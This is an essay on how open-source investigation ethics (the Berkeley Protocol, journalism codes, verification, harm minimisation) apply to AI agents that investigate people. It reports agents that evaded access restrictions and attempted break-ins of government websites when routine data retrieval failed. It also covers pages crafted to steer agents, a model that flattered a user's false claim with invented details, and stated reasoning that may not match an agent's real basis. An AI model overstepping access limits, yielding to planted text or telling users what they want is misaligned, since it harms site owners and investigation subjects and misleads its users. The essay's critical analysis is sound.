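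This rule needs no rewriting for agents, and a model could easily follow it. Two reports published by the AI research organisation Transluce show that some agents did not. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined public records of web traffic going back to at least March 2026. They found agents that got round restrictions on their internet access and, in May and June, tried to break into three public data providers, including an Australian government health website. The agents were working on ordinary data-retrieval tasks and turned to hacking after normal methods failed. The researchers linked two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own.

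A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described aggressive probing of sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and agencies in five states in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*. Some of this probing violated explicit usage policies. They also reported two crude and apparently failed hacking attempts, one against the US Department of Education and one against Library and Archives Canada. The Canadian requests concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and they do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI.

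The American case illustrates disproportionate collection. Agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the Department of Education's site, apparently to answer a question from a public test of web-search skill. The question was which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related bullying. Answering it takes eight numbers, two for each state. If all the traffic served that one question, the agents made more than 25,000 requests for each number. It is unclear how many agents took part, so no single agent was necessarily that wasteful. The department reported no impact on its services.

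Cable and colleagues found no case in these later records of an agent obtaining information that was not already public. They also found no evidence of a successful attempt in the earlier records, but could not rule one out because their traces were incomplete. On the day they published, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

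None of this shows how often agents ignore access limits, because agents that stopped at a barrier would probably have gone unnoticed. The agents were also not investigating individuals, and they may have been in training or testing rather than working for customers. Still, the tasks were dull and the information was public, so respecting access limits should have been easy. If an agent will try to break into a library catalogue for a statistic, an instruction to respect the limits of open sources is weak protection for someone's locked account.

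### Pretending to be someone else

The Berkeley Protocol recommends that investigators use virtual identities, meaning false online profiles, to view pages that require a login, so that a hostile government can't trace the research back to them. Social media platforms often forbid such profiles, so investigators have to weigh breaking the platforms' rules against their own safety. Under paragraphs 38 and 65, however, they should not use a false profile to join a closed group, see restricted posts or draw information out of anyone.

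An agent could follow this rule more consistently than people, since a developer can withhold the ability to open accounts or send messages. The rule may also need to be stricter for agents, because an agent could maintain hundreds of convincing false profiles. A person needs time and care to build one, and under the protocol, investigators should plan each identity and keep records of its use.

Journalists disagree about deception. Pérez de Acha leaves open whether a reporter may pose as a white supremacist to enter a Facebook group, and notes that European news organisations are much more permissive about undercover work than American ones. Journalists who defend deception usually rely on an editor who has considered the case and will answer for it in public. An AI agent acting on a stranger's request has no such editor, so it is reasonable to bar the agent from contacting anyone under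 a false identity, even if some newsrooms allow their reporters to do this.

### Whose interests does the agent serve?

Paragraph 37 tells investigators to protect themselves from inappropriate influence and to avoid conflicts of interest or, where they can't, put safeguards in place. An agent has no salary, career or friends in the army to protect, which removes some familiar conflicts, but its developer does have interests. For example, a researcher investigating the government websites above would have good reason not to rely on an OpenAI model alone to judge what OpenAI's agents had done.

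The user is a more common source of influence. An honest private investigator can tell a client that the evidence doesn't support their suspicion, or drop the case. Developers build agents to complete assigned tasks, so an agent asked to prove that the user's colleague leaked a document may investigate only that colleague. Instructing the agent to investigate rival explanations equally would help, and the protocol already requires this of people.

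People under investigation can also influence the agent through the pages it reads. Cheong and colleagues tested a mild form of this influence, using ordinary help text that presented extra personal details as useful. Someone who expects an investigation could write a page to steer an agent towards another suspect. Human investigators read misleading pages too, but if many investigators use the same model, one well-written page could mislead them all in the same way.

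### Competence when the user has none

The Berkeley Protocol requires investigators to have the training and technical skill for their work, and organisations to make sure that their staff follow procedures consistently. AI agents have much of the skill needed for searching, but the protocol also expects someone to understand the tools. Its checklist for new tools covers who owns them, whether anyone has audited them independently, where they store data, who can see that data and how often they change. A human rights group that uses a commercial agent may be sending the names of its witnesses to the developer, and the developer may change the model after the group has tested it.

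A trained team can deal with these problems. Its managers can choose an approved tool, limit what it may search and teach staff when to distrust it. *From Guidance to Proof* (Wright and Ysart, 2026) calls for a global standard that includes competence suited to each role and accountability for the use of AI. Such a standard could treat commissioning an agent as a separate role, with less training in search techniques and more in deciding what to ask for.

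The protocol is harder to apply to someone at home who uses an agent to investigate a named person. Its duties fall on investigators and organisations, and this user is neither in any sense the drafters had in mind. The agent can write the plan, apply the collection limits and keep the list of monitored accounts, but it can't testify, lose a licence or pay damages. The user may not know the duties exist, and the developer may never learn that the investigation took place.

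The law has a similar gap. Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* (2026) discusses who is responsible when an agent finds an unintended route to its goal. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is an offence if a person intends to gain it and knows that it is unauthorised. Someone who asked for school statistics and unknowingly set off an attempted break-in would seem to have neither the intention nor the knowledge. The developer may also have lacked both, at least until it read the logs.

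Some duties begin only after the search ends. Anyone who keeps personal material may have to secure it and comply with data protection law, and an organisation should decide beforehand who can see it and when to delete it. Someone who reads a dossier on a neighbour out of curiosity has probably decided none of this, and the file stays on their computer.

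## How do investigators verify a finding, and can an AI agent's work be checked?

The file on the neighbour may also be wrong. Investigators manage that risk through verification, which OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center divide into analysis of the source, the digital file and the content. Investigators should compare the results, because an item can pass one test and fail another. For example, an unedited video from an honest witness may arrive with the wrong date.

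### Source, file and content

Source analysis begins with finding out who first published the item. In the market case, the channel may have copied the video, and if so, the original uploader's reliability matters more than the channel's. Even a careful search finds only the "first copy found online", since someone may have deleted an earlier copy or shared the video in a private group first. The investigator then looks at the source's posting history, affiliations and funding. Precise claims are more useful than vague ones because they are easier to disprove. People also tend to trust a text written during the events more than one written long afterwards.

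Many sources are anonymous. Knowing the author helps, but investigators can usually authenticate an item without it. This matters for AI agents, which might otherwise take an instruction to verify a source as a reason to unmask someone who filmed an attack.

In technical analysis, investigators examine the file itself, including its metadata, which is information about the file such as when and sometimes where it was created. Social media platforms often strip or replace metadata when they process an upload, so missing metadata is not a sign of forgery, and the date in a downloaded video may only be the date the platform made its copy. If the file might have been altered, a forensic examiner can look for signs of editing.

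Content analysis compares what the item shows with facts that anyone can check, such as the weather that day or the position of a building. The investigator asks whether the item is complete and consistent, and whether other evidence supports it. Circular reporting is a common problem. If twelve websites describe the market strike but all rely on the same video, the investigator still has one source. The rooftop video was better evidence because a different person filmed the smoke from a different place.

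An agent can do much of this quickly, including reading years of posts in a language the investigator doesn't know and looking up the weather for every date in a collection. It can also mistake twelve copies of one claim for twelve confirmations, so a developer should have it trace each claim to the earliest source it can find and count claims with a shared origin once. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center advise special caution in recognising people and say that the work usually needs a trained forensic expert, which is a good reason not to treat an agent's opinion of a face as conclusive.

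### When the place is real and the picture is not

Geolocation, matching a picture to a place, is weaker evidence than it was when the protocol came out. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*, by staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajirish, Iran, in June 2025. Fact-checkers matched the buildings and judged the video genuine, but specialists in detecting AI-generated images found blurred patches and people who moved unnaturally in the blast, and suspected manipulation. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened. A match shows that the event could have taken place on that street, but it doesn't prove that the video is genuine, because a forger can also use a real street.

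The WITNESS staff also tested whether AI models would detect such problems. ChatGPT suggested two border crossings as possible locations for an AI-generated video of the Gaza border, without detecting that it was artificial. In another test, the staff edited a photograph of a burnt-out shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, so that the building looked intact, and added a timestamp from October 2025, three months after the fire. Gemini's response described the shadows and street activity as consistent with the timestamp. It mentioned the fire only when the staff asked whether the photograph showed the building as it looked now.

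These were individual examples from models that are now about a year old, so they are weak evidence of how often a current agent would make the same mistakes. The Kut test is still useful because Gemini could bring up the fact that exposed the forgery once someone asked the right question. A developer can build that question into the process by requiring an agent to look for evidence that an image is false before reporting it as genuine.

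### Rival explanations

Paragraph 30 of the Berkeley Protocol recommends that investigators guard against bias by considering rival explanations and having their work peer reviewed. An AI agent can list ten explanations for smoke over a market within seconds, but the list does little to reduce bias unless the agent also searches for evidence against each one, including the one its user prefers.

Users can easily push a model towards their own theory. When WITNESS staff asked a neutral question about a photograph of a missile strike in Kyiv, Gemini identified it correctly. When they said they had read that it showed the Los Angeles fires and asked Gemini to confirm this, it agreed and invented supporting details. A human assistant may also want to please the boss, but an investigator can at least withhold the theory from an AI agent. One agent could examine the photograph without being told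 what anyone suspects, and another could try to refute the first agent's answer.

However, using several agents is a weaker substitute for peer review than it appears. If three reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the reviewers are three copies of one model, they may all miss the same errors, and the figure could remain close to 20%. Using different models should help somewhat, though models trained on much of the same data may share mistakes. A person who knows the town is likely to be a more independent reviewer than a fourth agent.

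### Records, and what a second person can repeat

Paragraph 25 of the protocol requires investigators to document every step, including the tools they use. They should also write down their research question, keep established facts apart from assumptions, and record the search terms that led to relevant material. They don't have to record every search result, which OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center consider too much work for too little benefit.

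Software removes most of that work, because the program that runs an agent can log every query, page and tool with the exact time. The program should keep this log, since an agent's own account may leave something out or get it wrong. But few people will read 5,000 entries to check one sentence, so each claim in the report needs a direct link to its saved evidence. The log may also contain pages about many people who turned out to have no connection with the case, and the team will have to protect or delete those pages.

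Even a perfect log shows only what the agent did. The agent can add an explanation of why it reached a conclusion, but the model generates that explanation as it generates any other text, so the stated reason may not be the real one. For example, an agent might write that it linked two accounts because both owners restore old motorcycles, when it actually relied on a guess it had read earlier on a forum. A reviewer should therefore test the explanation by checking whether the cited page contains the fact and whether that fact would be enough on its own to link the accounts.

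Reproducibility is harder to preserve when an investigation relies on an AI model. Reports should describe their methods well enough for someone else to repeat them. But according to the Reuters Institute, a model's answer about the same image can change with the wording of the question, the language, the time of asking and updates that users can't see. Asking "Where is this?" may produce a different location than asking about the church in the background. WITNESS staff tested an image labelled as Gaza one day in October 2025 and got better answers when they tried again later.

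This objection is serious for some uses of agents and weak for others. Two human investigators would rarely make the same searches in the same order either. If an agent reports that the minaret in the market video stands at certain coordinates, anyone can compare the video with the satellite image, however the agent found the place. But if it reports that two anonymous accounts "sound like" the same person, a sceptic may have nothing to examine except the model's assessment, which may change if the model is asked again. Claims that something does not exist are also hard to check. A finding that there is no earlier copy of a video is only as good as the search behind it, so the log of that search is the main evidence.

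The distinction matters more in court. Users or developers must be able to explain an automated process there, and the head of an investigation may have to testify about the whole team's methods and decisions. A lawyer can't cross-examine an agent. Its developer could describe how the company built the model but often couldn't explain why it gave a particular answer. It is safest for the agent to find the minaret and for a person to make the comparison independently and testify about it.

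### Preserving the evidence

Agents are well suited to preserving evidence. For evidence that may go to court, investigators should save at least the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page. They should also compute a hash value, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Anyone can repeat the calculation later, and a different result shows that the file has changed. Investigators store the original separately from the copy they work on. IT experts recommend keeping three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place.

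Software can do all of this automatically, but a hash shows only that the file has not changed since capture, so a forged video can have a perfect chain of custody. Agents add another risk because they often work from summaries and translations. If an agent saves only its summary of a post and the author then deletes the post, nobody can check the summary. The software should save the original page before the agent interprets it, in an archive that the agent can add to but not change. A human reviewer can also check the saved original for text written to mislead the agent.

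### Testing the tool

The protocol's checklist for new tools, in its fifth annex, has no question about how often a tool gives a wrong answer. This gap mattered less when the tools mostly captured pages or organised files. An agent also draws conclusions, so a team should test it on old cases with known answers before relying on it. The tests should include forged items and questions that the evidence can't answer, because otherwise an agent that always names someone would seem better than it is. The Reuters Institute warns that models are less reliable where they have less local data, so the tests should also use the language and region of the planned investigation.

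Even if an agent makes no errors in 100 test cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error. A team would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the developer changes the model, and record which version produced each finding.

### Haystack: agents working for reporters

BBC Eye, the BBC's international investigations unit, has used agents in a real investigation with reporters in control. Members of the team describe their system, Haystack, in *Building a Multi-Agent AI System*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. They were investigating nationalist vigilante groups in Russia, where restrictions on journalism made online evidence especially useful. Haystack collected 10,000 social media posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments of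 them, or five to six per post. It checked for content such as nationalist ideology, violence against minorities and raids on migrants.

A supervisor agent assigned tasks to the other agents. One fetched posts, another assessed their text and images, and another turned a reporter's question, such as how many posts mentioned raids at work sites, into a database query. The reporters chose the groups, decided which posts the agents should assess and how many, and gave new instructions at every stage.

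The supervisor agent did not reliably follow reporters' directions until the team gave it examples of correct behaviour and had it ask about unclear requests. The team also considered letting the agents collect, assess and analyse posts in response to one complex prompt, but found that input from a reporter at each stage made guesswork less likely. Reporters at first asked whether a post "definitely" or "probably" described a raid, and they got more precise leads after they limited the answers to "yes", "no" and "not sure".

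The team checked samples of Haystack's output and adjusted the prompts before using it on more posts. They read the model's stated reasoning and manually reviewed the evidence behind the hundreds of leads it found. Russian experts confirmed the meaning of euphemisms the model had picked up, such as "visiting specialist" for a migrant worker. This process was close to what the protocol asks for, and the most important part of the process was treating the results as leads.

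However, GIJN gives no error rate, and checking leads does not reveal what the agents missed. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 posts describe raids, and an agent finds 450 of them but wrongly flags 95 others. Reviewers who read all 545 flagged posts will remove the 95 mistakes but will not see the 50 missed posts among the 9,455 the agent rejected. To find any of those, they would have to read some of the rejected posts too, and a random sample of 500 would contain only about two or three of the missed ones.

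That hardly matters if the reporters want good examples of raids. It matters more for comparisons, such as the team's finding that a group called Russkaya Obshina appeared to be the most active on the ground. If another group described its raids in more obscure slang, the agents could have missed more of its posts. The BBC had other evidence, including more than a dozen interviews, so its investigation did not depend on the count alone. Haystack also assessed what organisations had posted about their own activities. One wrong label barely changes a total drawn from 10,000 posts, but in a dossier it may be an accusation against the subject.

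### Who answers for a false statement?

Under paragraph 35 of the protocol, investigators who discover an error should correct it or tell someone who can limit the harm. If the work is widely distributed, others should ideally have a way to report mistakes. Newspaper readers, for example, can write to the editor. But when an AI agent gets something wrong, the user may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that it advised the user to check the agent's work.

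A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), considered that argument in a case about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and advised readers how to deal with them. The AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies, and the first source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

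The publisher and a subsidiary complained by email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

On May 28, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had generally held search engines liable only if they failed to act after someone notified them of an obvious violation, because a search engine links to pages that other people wrote. The Munich judges decided that an AI Overview is Google's own statement, because the AI had organised the material, answered in its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. If Google were not responsible for those claims, the publishers would have had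 nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites had never made them.

Google argued that readers could check the summary by following the links. The judges replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have discovered the truth, and that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it. They also said Google could have compared the summary with its sources and had not done so even after the complaints. They left open whether the duty to compare them begins only once someone complains.

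Comparing a claim with its cited source is the most basic step in verification, and software can do at least part of it before anyone sees the text. This check would probably have caught the citation of an article that never mentioned the publisher, but it would not catch a summary that accurately repeats a false claim from its source.

Google also failed to prove its damaging factual claims. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, Google had the burden of proof, and the customer reviews it submitted were mostly complaints about service. The publishers lost on the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because they had not shown it was false and the court did not consider it damaging enough to shift the burden to Google.

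The judgment is a preliminary injunction from a lower court. On June 12, Google said it would appeal and described the errors as specific and narrow, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). A Berlin court had already taken a different view on June 1. In a trademark and unfair competition case, it declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own statements, on the grounds that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), considers the Berlin approach arguably more realistic about how such summaries come about. That is a fair point about a summary that accurately reports what a website says, but it is much less convincing when the AI makes an accusation that no website contains.

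Agents that investigate people could easily produce accusations of that kind, because they combine facts from many pages. If other courts follow the Munich reasoning, a company that offers such an agent might be liable for a false inference in a dossier, and a user who published the inference would probably be liable too. An individual might also have claims under European data protection law, which did not apply to the publishers because they are companies. It is less clear who would be liable for the output of an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. The Munich judges relied partly on Google's control over the AI and its algorithms, and a developer has little control over a copy on someone else's computer.

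The publishers could complain because anyone who typed in their name could see the summary. The subject of a private dossier usually can't see it, and so can't complain. A company that runs an agent could record which users received which claims and notify those users when it discovers an error, but it would then have to store the dossiers, including their false accusations.

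## What do investigators choose not to seek or publish?

Correcting errors doesn't help someone whom an accurate finding has harmed. Publishing the correct location of a video, for instance, can lead soldiers to the person who filmed it. Investigators therefore practise harm minimisation. Before seeking or publishing something, they weigh the harm it could do to subjects, bystanders and sources, and work to reduce it. They may leave out information that is true, relevant and lawfully obtained.

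### The decision, step by step

Suppose that, several months into the investigation of the market strike, the rights group has evidence that the aircraft came from a particular air base and wants to show who commanded it. The best evidence is a photograph of a birthday party, posted by the commander's adult daughter. He is in uniform with the unit's badge on his sleeve, next to two small children and in front of a recognisable house.

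The group should first ask whether there is a public interest in the answer. ObSINT's *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023) distinguish the public interest from "what the public is interested in" and recommend a written statement of the investigation's public purpose. Specialists from organisations including EU DisinfoLab and the Centre for Information Resilience wrote the guidelines, according to DFRLab's *Enhancing Investigations with the ObSINT Guidelines* (2024). Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* (2020) says information must both serve an investigative purpose and be in the public interest. The commander's identity clearly qualifies, but the state of his marriage does not, even though it might interest more readers.

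Next, the group should ask whether the person is public or private. The Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 *Code* gives private people a stronger claim to control information about themselves than it gives public figures and others who seek power or publicity. The commander's daughter is a private person. His post and orders are public matters, but his medical history probably isn't, so the distinction works better when applied to a person's roles than to the whole person.

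It is also harder to apply to people who are briefly visible in public. Attending a march is a poor reason to treat someone as a public figure. *Privacy*, a textbook chapter for media students, describes the argument that people who want privacy shouldn't protest in public. It also warns that face recognition lets others use a news photograph in ways the photographer never intended. Most readers once couldn't have identified a stranger in a crowd, but now they may be able to find the person's name from a photograph.

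The group should then ask whether it needs a name. It has to name the commander to show who was responsible for the base, but it can report that soldiers were on the street without naming the man in uniform at the edge of the original video. The group shouldn't run the face search on him, because it would produce a list of men who resemble him, most or all of whom have no connection to the case.

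The birthday photograph could also expose the daughter, the children and whoever lives in the house. Bellingcat removes children from relevant images. It also gives the example of a video filmed from an activist's home, where publishing the location could lead the authorities there. Koenig, in *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes* (2024), describes the same conflict between showing how investigators located a video and protecting the person who filmed it.

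Sometimes the group can give its evidence to an authority instead of the public. It could send the original photograph to a war crimes prosecutor and publish only the conclusion. Bellingcat did something similar when it shared its videos of violence against journalists at Black Lives Matter protests with the Global Legal Action Network, which was building a case against British exports of riot equipment to the United States. But in the example of the activist's home, the local authorities are the danger, so sending evidence to the police can't be a universal rule.

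Finally, the group can withhold details. It might publish the commander's face and badge but leave out the house, the children and the daughter's account. ObSINT recommends a privacy review of the finished text, but also wants readers to be able to replicate the work. Where privacy prevents this, organisations should explain how they reached their conclusions. The group could also let an outside reviewer examine the full photograph in private.

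The commander should have a chance to respond before publication. Bellingcat offers a right of reply to people it accuses, except those it can't contact, such as spies and drug lords. The commander might show that he had transferred to another base a week before the strike.

Withholding details has never been fully reliable, because readers can repeat an open-source investigation. Aric Toler, then at Bellingcat, told Big Think that there was no good solution because "you can't control what the mob does." Agents make the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues' agent inferred an unlisted home address, so a similar agent might find the daughter's account from a cropped photograph and her father's name. An investigator could run an agent on a draft to see which withheld details it recovers, provided the agent doesn't disclose the draft or the results.

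### What the codes require

The 2014 code of the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) has seven instructions under "Minimize Harm." Most of them tell journalists to balance, recognise, realise or consider something, and none identifies a kind of information that journalists must never publish. Perhaps the most useful one for open-source investigators is that "legal access to information differs from an ethical justification to publish or broadcast." This is a good answer to anyone who defends publishing a dossier by saying that everything in it was already public.

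The lack of firm prohibitions is deliberate. The Society of Professional Journalists' ethics committee explains in the *SPJ Code of Ethics Comment Form* that the code is generally meant to make people notice ethical issues, not to solve them. For example, under the code, journalists should consider how long a story will remain available, but there is no rule for when to remove an old story that embarrasses someone.

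SPJ members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% in favour, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The new code keeps minimising harm as one of four principles and addresses machine-generated content and fairness in reporting allegations. The August draft made journalists responsible for their work "regardless of the tools and technology used." CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) explains that the drafters avoided the term "AI" so that the code would not date quickly.

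This principle works for a reporter who uses an agent, but less well for someone who doesn't consider themselves a journalist. The code is voluntary, and even some journalists may not feel bound by it. About a third of journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023, according to a Pew study cited in The Free Speech Center's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). Liz Kelly Nelson, who founded an organisation for independent journalists, told CJR that she wasn't sure how relevant the code still was.

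Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* is stricter than the SPJ code. It limits researchers to what is "reasonably required" to find evidence of suspected wrongdoing, which restricts what they seek as well as what they publish. They also need "fully justifiable public interest reasons" to publish private details. Editors won't publish articles that fall short, which gives the standards more force than the SPJ code, but somebody still has to decide what "reasonably" and "fully justifiable" mean. Researchers may use generative AI for tasks such as geolocation, but they must tell editors early, and a human employee must verify every result.

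ObSINT relies more on procedure. It recommends that organisations assess risks at the start, review privacy before publication and check afterwards for unintended consequences. Its principle of balance favours "what should be done over what technically can be done." The procedures leave a record that outsiders can inspect, but a careless organisation could complete the paperwork without changing any of its decisions.

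The Berkeley Protocol makes dignity a separate principle and asks investigators to be sensitive to the dignity of the people their work affects (paragraph 34). Koenig writes that dignity requires treating people as agents with inherent value and not as means to an end. Investigators should therefore never share videos of sexual violence unnecessarily, and should seek consent to use sensitive material that people have posted. They should also avoid treating an investigation as a game.

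The principle of dignity covers some wrongs that a calculation of harm might miss. If a team passes around humiliating footage of a dead soldier who has no living relatives, perhaps nobody suffers, but the team has still treated him badly. The principle also applies to the imbalance of knowledge that Pérez de Acha describes in *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*. A reporter may know a victim's location history and family situation before the victim knows the reporter exists, perhaps because the victim posted something in a moment of grief. An AI agent can give a reporter this advantage over hundreds of people at once.

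Many of these duties apply only once someone prepares to publish, so they may never apply to a person who orders a dossier on a former partner and reads it alone. The principles of dignity and data minimisation, and Bellingcat's limit on gathering evidence, could still protect the former partner, but only if someone applies them before the search.

### Two tasks with restraint built in

Trace Labs, a Canadian non-profit, runs events called Search Parties, in which teams of volunteers look for online information about real missing people. The teams submit their findings to volunteer judges and score points for useful ones. Teams may only observe, so they must not contact the missing person or their relatives and friends, or try to log in to anyone's account. Trace Labs passes the findings to law enforcement instead of publishing them.

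The rule about where findings go protects people in situations the volunteers can't see. An adult may have disappeared to escape someone at home, and the relative most anxious for her address may be the person she fled. Police can check that she is safe without telling the family where she lives. The ban on contact prevents a volunteer from alarming her or giving her parents false hope.

The points are harder to reconcile with Koenig's warning about treating investigations as games. Points can motivate people to do tedious work, but they can also reward a team for collecting as much as possible about a missing person's friends. AI agents would increase this risk. They could also overwhelm the judges, because a judge who spends three minutes on each submission can review 20 an hour, far fewer than a team of agents could produce.

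Europol began its "Stop Child Abuse – Trace an Object" campaign in 2017. When police have images of child abuse but have run out of leads, Europol publishes an object cropped from the background, such as a shopping bag or a piece of clothing, and asks the public where it comes from. The public never sees the child or the abuser. People send answers to Europol, which can pass leads to the police in the relevant country. Tips have helped police identify victims and offenders.

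This design is safer than telling participants to behave well, because they never receive the most dangerous information. They can't run a face search on someone whose face they haven't seen, and an incorrect answer about a shopping bag mostly wastes police time. The same restraint would work on an AI agent. It doesn't remove every risk, since if the object leads to a hotel, for example, someone might start guessing about its guests.

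Both designs need an organisation that can control the task and a recipient that participants can trust. A rights group investigating its own government may have no suitable police force to send its findings to. It can still copy Europol's method by giving volunteers only a crop of the minaret from the market video, without the street, the faces or the account name.

### False identities

Journalists and human rights researchers disagree about whether investigators may disguise their identity. Koenig writes that journalists are often not allowed to misrepresent themselves, while human rights researchers may use false profiles, known as sock puppets. The Society of Professional Journalists' 2014 code allows undercover methods only when open ones won't yield information vital to the public.

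The best argument for openness is that people can't decide whether to speak to a reporter if they don't know they are speaking to one. A deceived source may reveal something that endangers them, and their community may then refuse to talk to the next honest reporter. Deception also gives the accused a reason to question everything the investigator found.

The best argument for disguise is that openness may endanger the researcher. If she views a militia's page under her own name, the militia may discover the investigation and could then delete the evidence or threaten her relatives. If she reads only what the militia has posted for any visitor, a false profile protects her without persuading anyone to reveal anything.

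Investigators can more easily justify hiding their identity than lying to someone to obtain information. ObSINT makes roughly this distinction, since it allows sock puppets for researchers' security but says that data collection "should not be based on deception." Bellingcat goes further by permitting disguise to expose wrongdoing if the investigation is targeted and in the wider public interest. Its researchers must not needlessly draw in people who aren't targets.

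The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether investigators may enter a closed group under a false identity when no other method would reveal a serious crime. An absolute ban would sometimes protect the criminals, but allowing exceptions means relying on the judgement of whoever grants them.

### Naming low-level participants and masked officials

Pérez de Acha supports naming a military commander responsible for a documented atrocity but not publishing a private person's home address, phone number or daily routine. Many cases are less clear. A soldier who guarded a road during the atrocity was neither its commander nor a bystander, and a masked police officer is a public official who wants to remain unknown.

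People who favour naming low-level participants can point out that commanders depend on them. If only generals face consequences, a soldier who beats prisoners has little reason to stop. If the government refuses to prosecute its own soldiers, publication may be the only accountability victims can get. Naming a soldier may also prompt witnesses to come forward, and the soldier may know who gave the order.

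Opponents of naming foot soldiers worry about punishment without a trial. An online crowd can't fit the punishment to the offense as a court can, and a search for the soldier's name may return the accusation for the rest of his life. Koenig notes that some investigators of the January 6 riot shared alleged rioters' personal information in ways that created serious risks of retaliation, including against relatives and bystanders. The evidence may also be weaker than it is for commanders, whose appointments often leave official records. A foot soldier may be identifiable only by his face in a video, and crowds have named innocent people on such evidence.

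The objections to publishing a name are stronger when a prosecutor is willing and able to act, because investigators can then submit the name privately and publish only the person's unit and role. When no prosecutor will act, publishing the name is defensible if the person committed a serious act and the proof doesn't depend on a face match alone. Merely being present is a much weaker reason to name someone.

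The dispute about identifying masked officials became prominent in the United States in 2025, when immigration officers made arrests with their faces covered and activists began publishing names. The case for unmasking them is that they use force on behalf of the public. Someone who doesn't know which officer injured them may be unable to complain or sue, and an agency that lets its staff hide their identities makes its misconduct harder to investigate.

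The argument against naming officers is that a name can quickly lead to a home, and an officer's children have no responsibility for a raid. Officers also don't set the policy that makes people angry with them. Identification is unreliable too, because software that reconstructs the covered part of a face can only estimate what is under the mask. The result may look convincing but resemble someone who was never there.

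Both sides could accept visible badge numbers, with names available to courts and complaints bodies, if those institutions work. If they don't, the case for publication depends on the individual. An investigator with independent evidence that an officer beat a detainee has a good reason to name the officer, who still has a claim to privacy at home. A list of everyone who works for the agency is much harder to justify, because publishing it accuses hundreds of people without a finding about any of them.

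### Rules and judgement

SPJ's ethics committee separates simple instructions, such as "never plagiarize", from questions about consequences, such as when to grant a source anonymity. Some choices will always require weighing consequences. EU DisinfoLab's *Professional Ethics Training Kit* (2026), a course for journalists, civil society groups and technologists, assumes that rules and tools alone can't resolve some dilemmas, including when to expose a false narrative.

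A norm works well as a rule if someone can tell from an investigator's actions whether the investigator broke it. For example, it is fairly easy to check whether a published photograph shows a child's face, but not whether the photograph served the public interest. Most norms in this area combine a part that works well as a rule with a part that doesn't.

| Matter | Possible rule | Judgement that remains |
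|---|---|---|
| Home addresses | Do not publish a private person's address or daily routine | Whether other details give the address away |
| Children | Remove them from published images | Whether a child is still recognisable |
| Contact | Do not message a missing person or their relatives | Whether the case needs a trained person to approach them |
| False identities | Do not use one to obtain information from anyone | Whether a serious crime justifies an exception |
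| Naming | Do not name anyone from a face match alone | Whether the person's role and conduct justify a name |
| Sharing findings | Send them only to recipients approved in advance | Whether a recipient would misuse them |
| AI results | Have a person verify each one before publication | Whether the evidence is strong enough |

Investigators have no useful rule for deciding what is in the public interest, because the same fact can matter in one investigation and be gossip in another. They also have no useful rule for deciding who is a public person, except in easy cases such as a head of government. To weigh a victim's wish for accountability against the danger to an offender's family, they need to know the people and the place.

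Even simple rules have awkward exceptions. A reporter may discover that a minister on a modest salary owns a villa bought with bribes, so the story has to be about the house. The reporter can publish the price and ownership records without the street number, but readers may still recognise the villa. An editor can weigh that risk against the value of exposing the bribes and take responsibility for the decision.

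## Why do online crowds name the wrong person?

An online crowd has no editor to weigh such a risk. Its members can publish a name within minutes and rarely have to answer for the result. The best-known failure of these crowds is misidentification, or attributing an act, image or account to the wrong person. Cases from 2013, January 2026 and October 2026 followed much the same course. People leapt from a first clue to a name, the name spread, and the correction came too late to spare the person accused from harm.

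### Boston, 2013

On April 15, 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured 264. Users of Reddit, 4chan and other forums searched photographs of the scene for anyone who looked suspicious, particularly people with backpacks. The *New York Post* put two teenage runners on its front page under the headline "Bag Men", although neither was involved in the attack. According to GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013), investigators released pictures of the real suspects three days after the bombing partly to curb such rumours.

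Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, traced the crowd's response to those grainy pictures in a collection of 10.6 million tweets. About two and a half hours after the pictures were released, a former classmate tweeted that Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old Brown University student who had been missing for a month, looked like the second suspect. Reddit users took up the idea in a thread, and until about 2 a.m. people tweeted it one to three times a minute, mostly as speculation.

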